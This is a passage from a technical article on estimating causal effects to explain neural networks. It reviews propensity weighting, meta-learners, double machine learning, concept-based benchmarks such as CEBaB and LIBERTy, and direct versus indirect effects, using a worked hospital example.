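Khademi and Honavar compare six ways of computing the weights. Three estimate the propensity score first, using generalized linear models (IPTW), boosted models that sum many small models (PSWGBM), or a cross-validated mixture of several kinds of model (SUPER). The other three are designed more directly to achieve balance, meaning that the treatment is uncorrelated with the other inputs after weighting. CBPS fits a propensity model under that constraint, NPCBPS does so without assuming a form for the model,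 and OPTWEIGHT solves an optimization problem that allows a small imbalance.

In each case, a second step fits a model of the output to the weighted records. The paper states that the estimate is unbiased if either the treatment model or the output model is correct. A simple regression is seldom a correct model of a neural network, so in practice avoiding bias depends mostly on the weights.

### A test with twelve numbers

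The first experiment uses artificial data with a known answer. Each record has twelve numbers, and only the first three differ between the two classes. Khademi and Honavar ran a trained network on 1,000 such records and applied the six estimators to its outputs.

All six estimators found effects of the first three inputs, f1 to f3, with p-values below 0.01. The paper reports that they found no effect of any other input, but its table shows an estimate of −0.19 for f12 with p = 0.04 under four of them (CBPS, NPCBPS, IPTW and OPTWEIGHT), which is below the paper's threshold of 0.05.

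The apparent effect of f12 is probably due to chance. If nine irrelevant inputs are each tested at the 5% level and the tests are independent, there is a 37% chance of at least one false alarm. The four estimators all used the same 1,000 records, so their results don't independently confirm one another. But the network may have learned to rely slightly on f12, in which case the effect is real even though f12 has no bearing on the true class. Changing f12 and rerunning the network would show whether it did.

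The estimates for f3 run from 0.54 to 2.26, all highly significant, but the third number had no effect on the output of the recurrent network that Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained on a similar task. If both papers studied the same network, the observational estimates for f3 would be plainly wrong, but they probably studied different ones. Khademi and Honavar describe theirs as the three-layer network from the earlier paper. That network classified irises from four measurements, so it could not take their twelve inputs, and the earlier paper used a recurrent network with a single hidden unit to learn the sequences. The description therefore doesn't identify the network they studied, and the lack of effect in the earlier experiment doesn't refute their estimates.

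The estimates for f1 to f3 are unreliable anyway, because these inputs have almost no overlap. In every record, all three are near +1 or all three are near −1. To learn what f3 does on its own, an analyst would need records with f3 near −1 and the other two near +1, and 1,000 samples will contain none. Weights can't fix this, since they only change how much existing records count. If a network used f1 and ignored f3, its outputs would still follow f3 closely in these records.

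The sizes of the estimates are suspicious too. The output is a class label of 0 or 1, and f1 to f3 differ by about 2 between the classes, so a constant slope can't be much more than 0.5. All the reported slopes for these inputs are larger, some of them five times as large. The estimates for pure noise inputs are mostly near zero, as they should be, but this is an easy test because noise inputs are independent of everything else and a plain correlation would also have been near zero.

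### Digits and compressed images

The second experiment used a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Khademi and Honavar trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each 784-pixel image to ten variables and reconstructs the image from them. They then estimated the effect of each variable, rather than each pixel, on the predicted digit. The six estimators agreed on which variables mattered, and for the digit 3 they selected two. Setting either of these to zero produced an image that no longer looked like a 3, while keeping only these two produced a distorted but recognizable 3.

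The check assesses how the reconstructed image looks to a person. Feeding the altered images back to the digit classifier would have tested the claim about its output more directly. The compression also weakens the third assumption, because the classifier responds to pixels and ten numbers cannot preserve everything in 784 pixels. Any lost detail that affects the classifier and varies with a compressed variable is an unmeasured confounder, so recording the ten variables does not guarantee that every cause of the output is recorded.

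### Parkinson's disease and the duplicated input

The third experiment used real medical data. Over six months, 42 people with early-stage Parkinson's disease made 5,875 voice recordings at home (UCI dataset documentation, *Parkinsons Telemonitoring*, 2009). A network predicted each patient's score on the UPDRS, a standard severity scale, from age, sex and 16 voice measures.

The six estimators agree closely about age. About a voice measure called Jitter:RAP they disagree wildly, as these estimates from Khademi and Honavar show.

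| Estimator | Age | Jitter:RAP | Jitter:DDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPTW | 15.56 | −4,776 (p < 0.01) | 4,851 (p < 0.01) |
| SUPER | 15.54 | −4,804 (p < 0.01) | 4,880 (p < 0.01) |
| PSWGBM | 15.65 | −3,561 (p = 0.21) | 3,591 (p = 0.20) |
| CBPS | 16.12 | −2,714 (p < 0.01) | 2,536 (p = 0.01) |
| OPTWEIGHT | 16.81 | 3,055 (p = 0.38) | −3,029 (p = 0.38) |
| NPCBPS | 15.20 | 23,826 (p < 0.01) | 2,307 (p = 0.49) |

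The estimates for RAP are impossibly large and differ in sign, with p-values below 0.01 for both positive and negative estimates. Gupta's regression exercise on the same data gives the severity scale as 0 to 176 and the range of RAP as 0.0003 to 0.0575. A slope of 23,826 would change the predicted score by more than 1,300 points across that range. If the inputs were first rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as an age effect of about 16 points suggests, the change would be 23,826 points.

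The cause is almost certainly the neighbouring column, Jitter:DDP. Jitter is the irregularity of the vocal cords' vibration. UCI describes all five jitter columns only as measures of variation in fundamental frequency, without saying how they are related. The manual for the speech-analysis program Praat defines both RAP and DDP and notes that DDP is three times RAP (Boersma 2011, *Voice 2. Jitter*).

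The definitions show why. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the lengths of three consecutive vibrations. RAP compares the middle one with the average of all three:

p₂ − (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)/3 = (2p₂ − p₁ − p₃)/3

DDP compares one change in length with the next:

(p₃ − p₂) − (p₂ − p₁) = −(2p₂ − p₁ − p₃)

Both measures take absolute values, average them over the recording and divide by the average length, so DDP is exactly 3 × RAP. In the first row that Gupta prints, RAP is 0.00401 and DDP is 0.01204, and in the second they are 0.00132 and 0.00395. Both pairs match this ratio up to rounding in the fifth decimal place.

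The link eliminates overlap. RAP is always 0.004 in recordings with a DDP of 0.012, so the log contains no information about what the network does at that DDP when RAP is 0.002 or 0.006. In the weight p(t) / p(t | s), the density in the denominator is zero everywhere except for a spike at a single value. Any number an estimator returns reflects either rounding errors or the assumptions it uses in place of the missing data.

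In five of the six rows of the table, the two jitter estimates are nearly equal and opposite. One would expect this from two copies of the same measurement on a common scale, because a model can add any amount to one slope and subtract it from the other without changing its predictions. Gupta's regression, which predicts patients' recorded scores from the unscaled inputs, has the same pattern. Its slopes are 6,302 for RAP and −1,958 for DDP, with standard errors of 15,680 and 5,226. Raising RAP by 0.001 also raises DDP by 0.003, so their contributions of +6.3 and −5.9 points nearly cancel. Dropping DDP from the regression increases the total squared error only from 62,283 to 62,284.

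Two measures of loudness variation, Shimmer:APQ3 and Shimmer:DDA, have the same relationship in the printed rows. For example, where APQ3 is 0.01438, DDA is three times as large, at 0.04314. Their estimated effects are also unstable, and the estimate for APQ3 ranges from −1,095 to 5,119.

Khademi and Honavar acknowledge that the estimators sometimes disagree on size and sign, and they recommend trusting an attribution only where the methods largely agree. That rule correctly rejects RAP and DDP. It would keep age, sex and a few voice measures, which the paper calls consistent with the medical literature. However, all six estimators use the same log, so gaps in it can lead them to agree on a wrong answer. IPTW and SUPER also return almost the same number for nearly every voice measure, so agreement between those two adds little evidence.

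Even the age estimate deserves some caution. The 42 patients have only a few dozen distinct ages, and if the voice measures can identify a speaker, they almost determine the speaker's age. It is safer to first predict each input from the others. If the prediction is nearly perfect, there is no overlap, and the effect of that input alone shouldn't be estimated from the log.

### Is observation enough?

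Khademi and Honavar base their method on the conjecture that any causal effect one could compute from a full structural model of a network can be estimated equally well from the network's outputs on a large enough sample of inputs.

Without overlap, effects cannot be estimated from the log alone. If the hospital treats every severe patient and no mild one, the three formulas from the first section, with treatment effects of −2, 0 and +4 days, all fit the log perfectly, and more patients would not help to tell them apart. Weighting fails because it divides by the propensity of treatment, which is zero among mild patients. Anyone who can run the network can tell the formulas apart with a single query for a treated mild patient, for whom they return 8, 10 and 14 days.

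The paper supports its conjecture by arguing that a model derived from a trained network cannot contain information that was absent from the training data. The same hospital is a counterexample. All three formulas fit the training data equally well, so which one a network learns depends on things like its random starting values. Which formula it learned is a fact about the network that no amount of data from this hospital would reveal.

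The conjecture holds if it lets the analyst choose the sample, because the sample can then include treated mild patients, and the outputs will reveal the effect. Khademi and Honavar assume this kind of access, since they require that the analyst can supply any input and observe the response. But choosing inputs and observing outputs is an experiment, and an analyst who can run one does not need propensity scores, because they can overwrite the input in every record and average the outputs.

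This also weakens the paper's main objection to the method of Chattopadhyay and colleagues, that it needs the network's structure and constants. The Taylor formula does need second derivatives, but the plain average only requires running the network. Weighting is useful in a narrower situation than the paper suggests, when the log is complete and has good overlap but nobody can query the network, for example because its owner has withdrawn it.

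Querying the network directly always returns a number, but it may not be of much interest. For example, the network's output for a RAP of 0.004 and a DDP of 0.03 is correct under its formula, but no voice could produce that pair. For most purposes it makes more sense to treat RAP and DDP as one input and change them together. That joint effect can be estimated from the log, provided the pair overlaps with the remaining inputs.

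Fitting a regression to the log and querying the regression instead of the network does not solve the problem. The regression has to extrapolate to input combinations missing from the log, and its predictions for them depend on the functional form the analyst chose.

### Testing for independence instead

A more modest aim is to find out whether the network uses a feature at all, without measuring how much. Reimers, Runge and Denzler, in *Using Causal Inference to Globally Understand Black Box Predictors Beyond Saliency Maps*, describe a classifier that separates red circles from green squares by their shape. Colour is highly correlated with its output but does not affect it. The correlation disappears among objects of the same class, so their method tests whether the feature and the prediction are independent given the ground-truth outcome.

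The justification is a causal diagram in which the ground truth influences the studied feature, the other features and the training data. If the network doesn't use the feature, every path between feature and prediction passes through the ground truth, so holding the ground truth fixed blocks them all. Any remaining association is taken as evidence that the network uses the feature. The feature can be anything computable from the input, such as the average of a temperature map, which is an advantage over methods that score pixels one by one.

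The experiment used 8 × 8 grids of numbers, each generated as α × noise + β. The task was to recover α, which determines the numbers' spread, while β shifts their mean. Reimers and colleagues tested four predictors on 10,000 grids and counted a feature as used if the p-value was below 0.01.

| Predictor | Mean squared error | p-value, sample mean | p-value, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation formula | 0.0026 | 0.51 | 0.0014 |
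| Convolutional neural network | 0.0153 | 0.46 | 0.0091 |
| Linear model | 0.0840 | 0.0052 | 0.37 |
| Oracle that returns the true α | 0 | 0.059 | 0.073 |

The first predictor uses only the standard deviation, and the test detects this. The linear model cannot compute a standard deviation, and the test shows that it relied on the mean, which helps explain its large error. The oracle does not use the grid. Its output correlates strongly with the standard deviation, but the test correctly detects no use of either feature once α is fixed.

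The p-values suggest that the test is not very sensitive, so it could easily miss a weaker dependence. The first predictor's output *is* the sample standard deviation, so the two are identical in all 10,000 cases, yet the p-value is as high as 0.0014. For the neural network, the p-value is just below the threshold.

The method suits some data on which weighting fails. In the twelve-number task, f1, f2 and f3 are correlated only because each depends on the class, so they vary independently within a class. If a network ignored f3, its score would be unrelated to f3 within each class, and the test could detect this from a log that records the score and not just the final label.

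The test would give a wrong result on the hospital's log. The ground truth there is the patient's actual recovery time, and doctors chose the treatment by severity, so treatment and severity remain associated among patients who took equally long to recover. If actual recovery times vary around the predictions in the hospital's table, then among patients who took 12 days, the treated ones would be mostly severe cases and the untreated ones mostly mild. A network that used severity but not treatment would still give the two groups different predictions, so the test would wrongly indicate that it uses treatment.

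Reimers and colleagues explicitly assume that only the ground truth confounds the features, and this example violates that assumption. They also warn that a network can use a feature without producing any dependence that the test could detect, as when two effects cancel or when the output depends on whether exactly one of two features is present. The analyst also has to propose the features to test.

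## How do meta-learners estimate effects that differ from case to case?

Propensity weighting estimates an input's average effect over all the cases in a log, but the effect often differs from case to case. In 17 field experiments before the 2014 US midterm elections, covering 1.96 million potential voters, a letter about people's own voting record raised turnout by about 2.2%. A campaign would want to know whose turnout the letter raised. *Transfer Learning for Estimating Causal Effects using Neural Networks* (Künzel, Stadie and colleagues, 2018) reanalyzes the experiments to estimate how the effect depends on a voter's age, past turnout and other traits.

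They estimate the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), which is the average effect among cases with the same background x:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Y(1) is the result a case would have with the treatment, and Y(0) is its result without it. Y can be a network's output or a real-world outcome, and X is the adjustment set. If X blocks every back-door path and there is overlap, the CATE can be computed from a log:

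τ(x) = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x)

Here μ₁(x) is the average of Y among treated cases with background x, and μ₀(x) is the same average among untreated ones. Averaging τ(x) over the population gives the ACE.

For the hospital's network, f = 10 − 2T + 6S, the CATE is −2 days at both severities. If a second network had the formula f = 10 − T + 6S − 2TS, its CATE would be −1 day for mild cases and −3 days for severe ones. Half the cases are severe, so both networks would have an ACE of −2 days, and we couldn't distinguish them by their ACE.

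A meta-learner is a method that combines ordinary regression models into an estimate of τ(x). The models can be anything from a straight line to a large neural network. The term is unrelated to "meta-learning" in the sense of learning to learn.

### One model or two

The S-learner (S for "single") fits one model μ̂(x, t) to all the records, with the treatment as an ordinary input. It then runs the model twice for each case and takes the difference:

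τ̂(x) = μ̂(x, 1) − μ̂(x, 0)

The T-learner (T for "two") fits one model to the treated records and another to the untreated ones, and subtracts their predictions:

τ̂(x) = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x)

On the hospital's log of 1,000 patients, a linear S-learner that includes severity recovers the network's formula and estimates an effect of −2 days for every patient. The T-learner predicts 8 and 14 days for treated mild and severe patients, and 10 and 16 for untreated ones, so its estimate is also −2. Without severity in the adjustment set, both learners compare the raw group averages, 12.8 days for treated patients and 11.2 for untreated ones, and return +1.6. A meta-learner is only a way of computing the adjustment formula, so it can't correct for a missing confounder.

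The two learners do differ on the second network. The T-learner correctly returns −1 and −3. The linear S-learner has a single coefficient for treatment, so it always returns −2, which is the correct average effect but not the effect for any individual patient. A more flexible model can fix this.

With flexible models, however, the S-learner can bias effects towards zero, especially when there are many features, as Pros and Vitrià (2024) warn in *Neural Networks with Causal Graph Constraints*. An extreme example is a decision tree allowed only one split of the original hospital's records. Splitting on severity accounts for 90% of the variation in the predictions and splitting on treatment for 10%, so the tree splits on severity. It then predicts 9.6 days for mild cases and 14.4 for severe ones regardless of treatment, so the S-learner estimates an effect of zero.

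This happens because training rewards accurate predictions, and treatment adds little accuracy once the model uses severity. Penalties on large coefficients have a similar but milder effect. With many inputs, some will also correlate with the treatment, and the model can use them in its place. The T-learner always accounts for the treatment, because it separates the records by treatment before fitting anything. With one-split trees, it still returns −2.

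Neither of the T-learner's models can learn from the other group's records, which is why Künzel and colleagues call it inefficient. Suppose recovery time follows a complicated curve with age, treatment always shortens it by 2 days, and only 10 of 1,000 patients received treatment. The untreated records are enough to trace the curve, but the ten treated records are too few to fit much more than a straight line. The gap between the curve and the line changes with age, so the T-learner will wrongly estimate that treatment works better at some ages than at others.

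### Learners that add a second step

The X-learner copes better with such lopsided groups. It starts like the T-learner, then computes an imputed effect for each record, using a prediction in place of the result that nobody observed. *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) gives the formulas:

treated records: D = Y − μ̂₀(x)

untreated records: D = μ̂₁(x) − Y

The learner fits a model τ̂₁ to the treated records' imputed effects and a model τ̂₀ to the untreated records' effects, and averages the two:

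τ̂(x) = g(x) × τ̂₀(x) + (1 − g(x)) × τ̂₁(x)

The propensity score often works well as the weight g(x), according to *Neuroevolutionary Feature Representations for Causal Inference* (2022). In the age example, subtracting the well-estimated curve from the ten treated patients' results gives −2 for each patient. The propensity score is 0.01, so these ten differences get nearly all the weight.

The X-learner has no reliable protection against wrong outcome models. If the hospital's outcome models leave out severity, the imputed effect for mild patients is −3.2 days among the treated and +2.8 days among the untreated. The propensity weights cancel these errors in this symmetric example, but they won't in general.

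The R-learner removes the influence of X from both the result and the treatment. It first fits a model m̂(x) that predicts Y from X alone, and a model π̂(x) of the propensity score. It then looks for the function τ that minimizes

Σ [(Y − m̂(x)) − (T − π̂(x)) × τ(x)]²

In the hospital, mild patients have an average prediction of 9.6 days and a propensity of 0.2. An untreated mild patient's prediction is 0.4 days above that average, and their treatment value of 0 is 0.2 below the propensity. A treated mild patient's prediction is 1.6 days below the average, and their treatment value of 1 is 0.8 above the propensity. Dividing the difference in prediction by the difference in treatment gives −2 days in both cases.

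The squares in the R-learner's loss give more weight to records where treatment varies more. This matters if the analyst fits a single number although effects differ. Suppose the effects are −1 for mild and −3 for severe patients, and doctors treat 50% of the mild and 90% of the severe ones. The R-learner then estimates about −1.5, although the true average is −2.

The doubly robust learner, or DR-learner, starts from the T-learner's estimate and uses the propensity score to correct it. For each record it computes

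φ = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x) + T × (Y − μ̂₁(x)) / π̂(x) − (1 − T) × (Y − μ̂₀(x)) / (1 − π̂(x))

and then fits a model that predicts φ from x. To see the correction at work, suppose the outcome models leave out severity, so that they predict 12.8 days for every treated patient and 11.2 for every untreated one. The propensity scores are correct.

| Severity | Treatment | Patients | Initial estimate | Correction | φ |
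|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | No | 400 | 1.6 | +1.5 | 3.1 |
| Mild | Yes | 100 | 1.6 | −24 | −22.4 |
| Severe | No | 100 | 1.6 | −24 | −22.4 |
| Severe | Yes | 400 | 1.6 | +1.5 | 3.1 |

The average of φ is −2 in each severity group, even though the outcome models had the wrong sign. No single φ is close to −2, so only the averages are meaningful. As with weighting, poor overlap makes the estimate noisy.

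The general reason is that the two models' errors multiply. For the treated half of the formula, the average error at x is

(μ̂₁(x) − μ₁(x)) × (π̂(x) − π(x)) / π̂(x)

The error in the result is a product of two factors, one from the outcome model's error and one from the propensity model's, so it is zero if either model is right. Two small errors multiply to a much smaller one. For example, if the outcome model is off by a day and the propensity estimate is 0.22 instead of 0.20, the result is off by only 0.09 days.

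The next table gives each learner's estimate for the hospital when one or both models leave out severity. A propensity model without severity returns 0.5 for everyone.

| What leaves out severity | S- and T-learner | R-learner | DR-learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Outcome model only | +1.6 | −2 | −2 |
| Propensity model only | −2 | −1.28 | −2 |
| Both models | +1.6 | +1.6 | +1.6 |

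The last row is what happens when nobody recorded severity. A missing confounder spoils both models at once, so double robustness doesn't help.

### Cross-fitting and double machine learning

A flexible model can memorize its training records. If m̂(x) in the R-learner reproduces every recorded Y exactly, then Y − m̂(x) is always zero, and so is the estimated effect. The standard remedy is cross-fitting. The analyst divides the log into, say, five parts, fits the outcome and propensity models on four of them, and computes the differences for the fifth. The analyst repeats this until each part has been held out once, so every record's differences come from models that were not trained on that record.

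Double machine learning combines cross-fitting with formulas like those of the R- and DR-learners, in which small errors in the preliminary models nearly cancel. Its best-known version assumes that the treatment has one constant effect θ:

Y = θT + g(X) + noise

The analyst predicts Y from X and T from X, then regresses the residuals of Y on the residuals of T. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2026) that this addresses two biases. Regularization bias comes from errors in the preliminary models, such as the shrinkage in the one-split tree. Overfitting bias comes from using the same records to fit those models and to estimate the effect.

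The method still needs accurate preliminary models. Ahrens and colleagues revisit a study that used the text of job postings as controls to estimate how pay affects the time it takes to fill jobs on an online labour platform. The estimates varied enough between reasonable choices of machine learning model to change the conclusion. Xiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Double Machine Learning for Accurate Causal Effect Estimation*, also report that the method gives biased and unstable estimates in small samples or with many variables, though they are proposing a rival method.

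When the data are images or text, a learned summary used as a control may contain the treatment. *Estimating Visual Attribute Effects in Advertising from Observational Data* (2026) discusses this problem in studies of whether a visual attribute of an advertisement affects consumer engagement. If the summary contains the attribute, adjusting for it removes part of the effect under study. The propensity model can also predict the treatment almost perfectly from the summary, which removes overlap.

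### For its own output, the network is already an exact S-learner

An S-learner needs a function that takes the treatment and the background and returns the average result. If the result in question is the network's output, the network *is* that function, and it has no estimation error. The effect for any patient is

τ(x) = f(1, x) − f(0, x)

which takes two runs of the network. The more elaborate recipes add nothing. With f as the outcome model, every difference between Y and its prediction is zero, so the DR-learner's correction vanishes and its φ is again f(1, x) − f(0, x). Fitting a separate S-learner to the network's predictions would only approximate a function that the analyst already has.

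This probably explains why few papers apply meta-learners directly to network attribution. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that a feature in a language model's context could serve as the treatment in double machine learning, but only as an example. Crabbé, Curth and colleagues (2022) work in the opposite direction in *Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability*, using attribution methods to check whether networks that estimate treatment effects have found the inputs that make the effect vary.

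Meta-learners are useful for explaining a network when running it twice is impossible or would not measure the effect of interest. For example, an analyst may have only a log from a network that nobody can query. Meta-learners then need overlap, just as weighting does.

The target can also be the real outcome. Suppose the hospital's network had learned the one-split tree, so that it predicts 9.6 days for mild patients and 14.4 for severe ones. Treatment then has no effect on the network's output, so an attribution of zero is correct. But suppose mild patients actually recover in an average of 10 days without treatment and 8 with it, severe patients in 16 and 14, and there are no other confounders. The DR-learner can use this network as its outcome model and correct it with the recorded outcomes. For mild patients, φ averages −8 among the 100 treated and −0.5 among the 400 untreated, which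 gives −2 overall. The average for severe patients is also −2. Treatment therefore shortens recovery by 2 days in both groups, although its attribution in the network is zero.

In the remaining case, the feature of interest is a concept. A network that rates restaurant reviews takes words as inputs, so "food quality" is not one of its inputs. To measure its effect, someone has to rewrite the review to change what it says about the food, or estimate how the rating would change if they did.

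### Restaurant reviews with one thing changed

In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) started from 2,299 reviews on the booking site OpenTable and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them, changing the verdict on one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) while keeping the rest. For example, a review that praised the lobster but complained about a rude waiter might become one that complained about both. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people labelled each text, and in 99% of the edits the majority label for the edited aspect matched the intended change.

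Comparing a network's predictions for a review and its edited version gives the effect of the concept on that review's prediction. In BERT, a network trained to predict one to five stars, changing the food from bad to good raised the prediction by 1.90 stars on average, and changing the noise from bad to good raised it by 0.75. The edits are not perfect counterfactuals. When two people edited the same review under the same instruction, the resulting star ratings sometimes differed, usually by no more than one star.

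The benchmark tests how well explanation methods estimate these effects without seeing the edited versions. The S-learner here is a logistic regression that predicts the network's output from the four concept labels. It estimates a concept's effect as the change in the regression's prediction when that concept's label changes and the others stay fixed. It doesn't need access to the network's internals, but it needs the labels, which a separate model predicts from the text.

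Abraham and colleagues compare each estimate with the true effect by overall distance, by direction regardless of size, and by size regardless of direction. These are the errors for BERT on the five-star task, where lower is better.

| Method | How it estimates the effect | Distance | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-learner | Regression on concept labels | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Matching | Finds a real review with the desired labels | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
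| INLP | Removes the concept from internal values | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CONEXP | Compares raw averages | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| TCAV | Slope along an internal direction for the concept | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| CausaLM | Trains a second model that lacks the concept | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides the prediction among concepts | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | Difference of two random predictions | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

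The S-learner ranks first on distance, third on direction and second on size. It also had the lowest distance error for the other three networks in the five-star task. The paper's main conclusion, however, is that matching, which was meant as a simple baseline, beats nearly everything else. The average of the three errors is 0.62 for matching and 0.64 for the S-learner, so they are practically tied on this task. When the network only has to tell positive reviews from negative ones, matching is well ahead, with a distance error of 0.19 against 0.31.

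The two methods probably err differently because the regression returns the same effect for all reviews with the same labels, while matching runs the network on a real review. Returning a single effect keeps the regression's overall error low but misses unusually large or small effects. Matching produces effects of realistic sizes, but the matched review also differs from the original in ways that the labels don't capture.

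CONEXP compares all reviews with good food to all reviews with bad food, so it is the counterpart of the hospital's +1.6. The S-learner beats it on all three measures, as expected if adjusting for the other aspects helps. But the S-learner also uses the labels of the particular review, which CONEXP doesn't, so the adjustment may not account for the whole difference. The S-learner's 0.74 is still much closer to the random guess's 0.94 than to zero.

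### What later benchmarks found

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu et al., 2022) extends the S-learner's idea by replacing the regression with a second network, the proxy. The proxy takes the review and a marker for the desired change, such as "food: negative", and learns to predict the original network's output on the edited review. The training data can be human edits (19,684 pairs) or pairs of real reviews whose labels differ in only one aspect (74,574 pairs). Both versions beat the previous best results on CEBaB, but each network to be explained needs its own proxy.

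Using a large language model to do the rewriting avoids this training. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, derive the adjustment set from a causal diagram and write it into the prompt. The language model must change one concept, keep its confounders fixed, and let the concept's consequences change. This worked better than matching on CEBaB, though matching was up to 1,000 times faster. *RATE* (2024) applied rewriting to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and found that naive comparisons were substantially biased.

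A newer benchmark, *LIBERTy*, reversed the ranking of rewriting and matching. In it, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) replace human edits with texts from a known structural causal model. They built three datasets: interviews with nurses about workplace violence, patients' descriptions of symptoms, and job applicants' personal statements. Each has at least eight concepts that influence one another. To change an applicant's gender, for example, they set the new value, recompute the education and work experience that depend on it, and have the language model GPT-4o write the statement again from the same template and personal details.

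They tested eight explanation methods on five networks. The first number below is the average of CEBaB's three errors. The second is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly orders the effects of two changes, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, with a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
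| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from internal values | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Toker and colleagues suggest that rewriting did well on CEBaB because language models are good at imitating human edits, which were the standard there. In LIBERTy, a correct rewrite depends on how much a change in gender alters education, which the text alone doesn't reveal. But LIBERTy also suits matching unusually well. GPT-4o wrote all the texts from the same causal model, so the candidates for a match come from exactly the right distribution. An analyst with real documents may not have such a collection. LIBERTy did not test an S-learner, so it is unclear how well a regression on concept labels would do on these longer texts.

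### Choosing an estimator without knowing the answer

An analyst can choose between ordinary prediction models by testing them on held-out records, but can't test effect estimates this way because no record contains both Y(1) and Y(0). A common substitute is to fit another estimator to the held-out records and choose the candidate that agrees with it most, though the choice then depends on that estimator.

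Mahajan, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Analysis of Model Selection for Heterogeneous Causal Effect Estimation*, tested how well such scores work. They trained 415 estimators on each of 78 datasets with simulated outcomes, so the true effects were known, and used each of 34 scores to pick one. The table shows how much larger the chosen estimator's error was than the best estimator's, so 0.56 means 56% larger.

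| Checking estimator | 75 competition datasets | Job training A | Job training B | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-learner | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Doubly robust | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| S-learner | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| R-learner | 4.0 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Doubly robust scores were among the best on every dataset, and so was the simple T-learner score, provided automatic tuning had chosen its models well. Scores based on the S-learner did worse except on the twins data, where the difference was within the margin of error. An earlier comparison, which used only one kind of simulated data, had favoured the R-learner's score. Mahajan and colleagues recommend first choosing the best version of each type of learner and then comparing the winners. This improved the result in about 29% of cases and never made it significantly worse.

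Estimators chosen using even the best scores often had much larger errors than necessary, and *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* (2024) finds no clear rules for choosing a meta-learner. The choice may be easier when explaining a network. If the network's owner allows even a few hundred queries, the analyst can use them to change the treatment, record how the output changes, and keep the estimator whose estimates are closest to the recorded changes.

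## What changes when some inputs cause others?

Overwriting the severity input to the hospital's network while leaving treatment unchanged raises the average prediction by 6 days. In the hospital, severe patients are also four times as likely to get the treatment, which shortens the prediction. To measure how much longer predictions become when patients get sicker, an analyst also has to include this effect of severity through treatment.

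### Direct, indirect and total effects

Suppose an input X changes from a baseline value x* to a new value x. Let Z be the other inputs that X affects, and let Z(x) be the values they take when X is set to x. The effects of X on the output f are:

Total effect = E[f(x, Z(x))] − E[f(x*, Z(x*))]

Direct effect = E[f(x, Z(x*))] − E[f(x*, Z(x*))]

Indirect effect = E[f(x*, Z(x))] − E[f(x*, Z(x*))]

For severity, X is S, the baseline is a mild case, and Z is treatment. The formulas need four averages, two of which are for combinations that never occur at the hospital.

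| Severity given to the network | Share of patients treated | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20%, as for mild cases | 9.6 |
| Severe | 20%, as for mild cases | 15.6 |
| Mild | 80%, as for severe cases | 8.4 |
| Severe | 80%, as for severe cases | 14.4 |

The direct effect is 15.6 − 9.6 = +6 days. The indirect effect is 8.4 − 9.6 = −1.2 days, because the share of patients who get a treatment that takes off 2 days rises by 60 percentage points. The total effect is 14.4 − 9.6 = +4.8 days.

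Here the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, and Reddy and colleagues describe the total as their sum. With these formulas, that is only guaranteed if X and Z do not interact. In the second network from the previous section, f = 10 − T + 6S − 2TS, treatment works better on severe cases. Severity's direct effect is +5.6 and its indirect effect is −0.6. These add up to +5.0, but the total effect is +3.8. The difference of −1.2 arises only when severity and treatment change together, so neither separate effect includes it.

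The second network also has more than one direct effect. Severity adds 6 days for an untreated patient and 4 for a treated one. These are controlled direct effects, which fix Z at a chosen value. The +5.6 is the natural direct effect, which keeps Z at the value it would have had at the baseline. Kancheti and colleagues illustrate the difference with a trial of a drug that lowers body mass index and also changes how much people exercise. If the organisers give everyone a gym membership, so that everyone exercises enough, the trial measures a controlled direct effect. If they give it only to people who already exercised, it measures the natural direct effect. If they leave exercise alone, it measures the total effect.

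### Adjusting for every other input gives the direct effect

An analyst who adjusts for all the other inputs compares severe with mild patients who had the same treatment. The difference is 16 − 10 = 6 days among the untreated and 14 − 8 = 6 among the treated. This is the direct effect, because holding treatment fixed blocks the path S → T → f.

The backdoor criterion rules out adjusting for treatment when estimating the total effect of severity (S), because treatment is a descendant of severity. No arrow points into S in the hospital's diagram, so no adjustment is needed, and simply comparing severe and mild patients gives the correct effect, 14.4 − 9.6 = +4.8. The same simple comparison between treated and untreated patients gave the wrong sign for the effect of treatment.

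Each input therefore needs its own adjustment set. A regression of the predictions on both inputs gives coefficients of −2 for treatment and +6 for severity. Treatment affects no other input, so −2 is its total effect. Severity also changes the predictions by affecting treatment, so +6 is only part of its total effect.

### Adding links between the inputs

A standard network has no connections between its inputs, so changing the severity input does not change the treatment input, and the indirect effect within the network is exactly zero. Reddy and colleagues therefore add trainable connections between inputs, following a causal graph that the analyst supplies. If the analyst knows only part of the graph, they add only the known links.

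Each pass through the training data has two phases. In the first, the links are frozen, and the rest of the network learns to predict the outcome from the recorded inputs. In the second, the network receives recorded values only for inputs that have no causes in the graph. It computes the others from their causes through the links, and everything is trained together. The loss in this phase is

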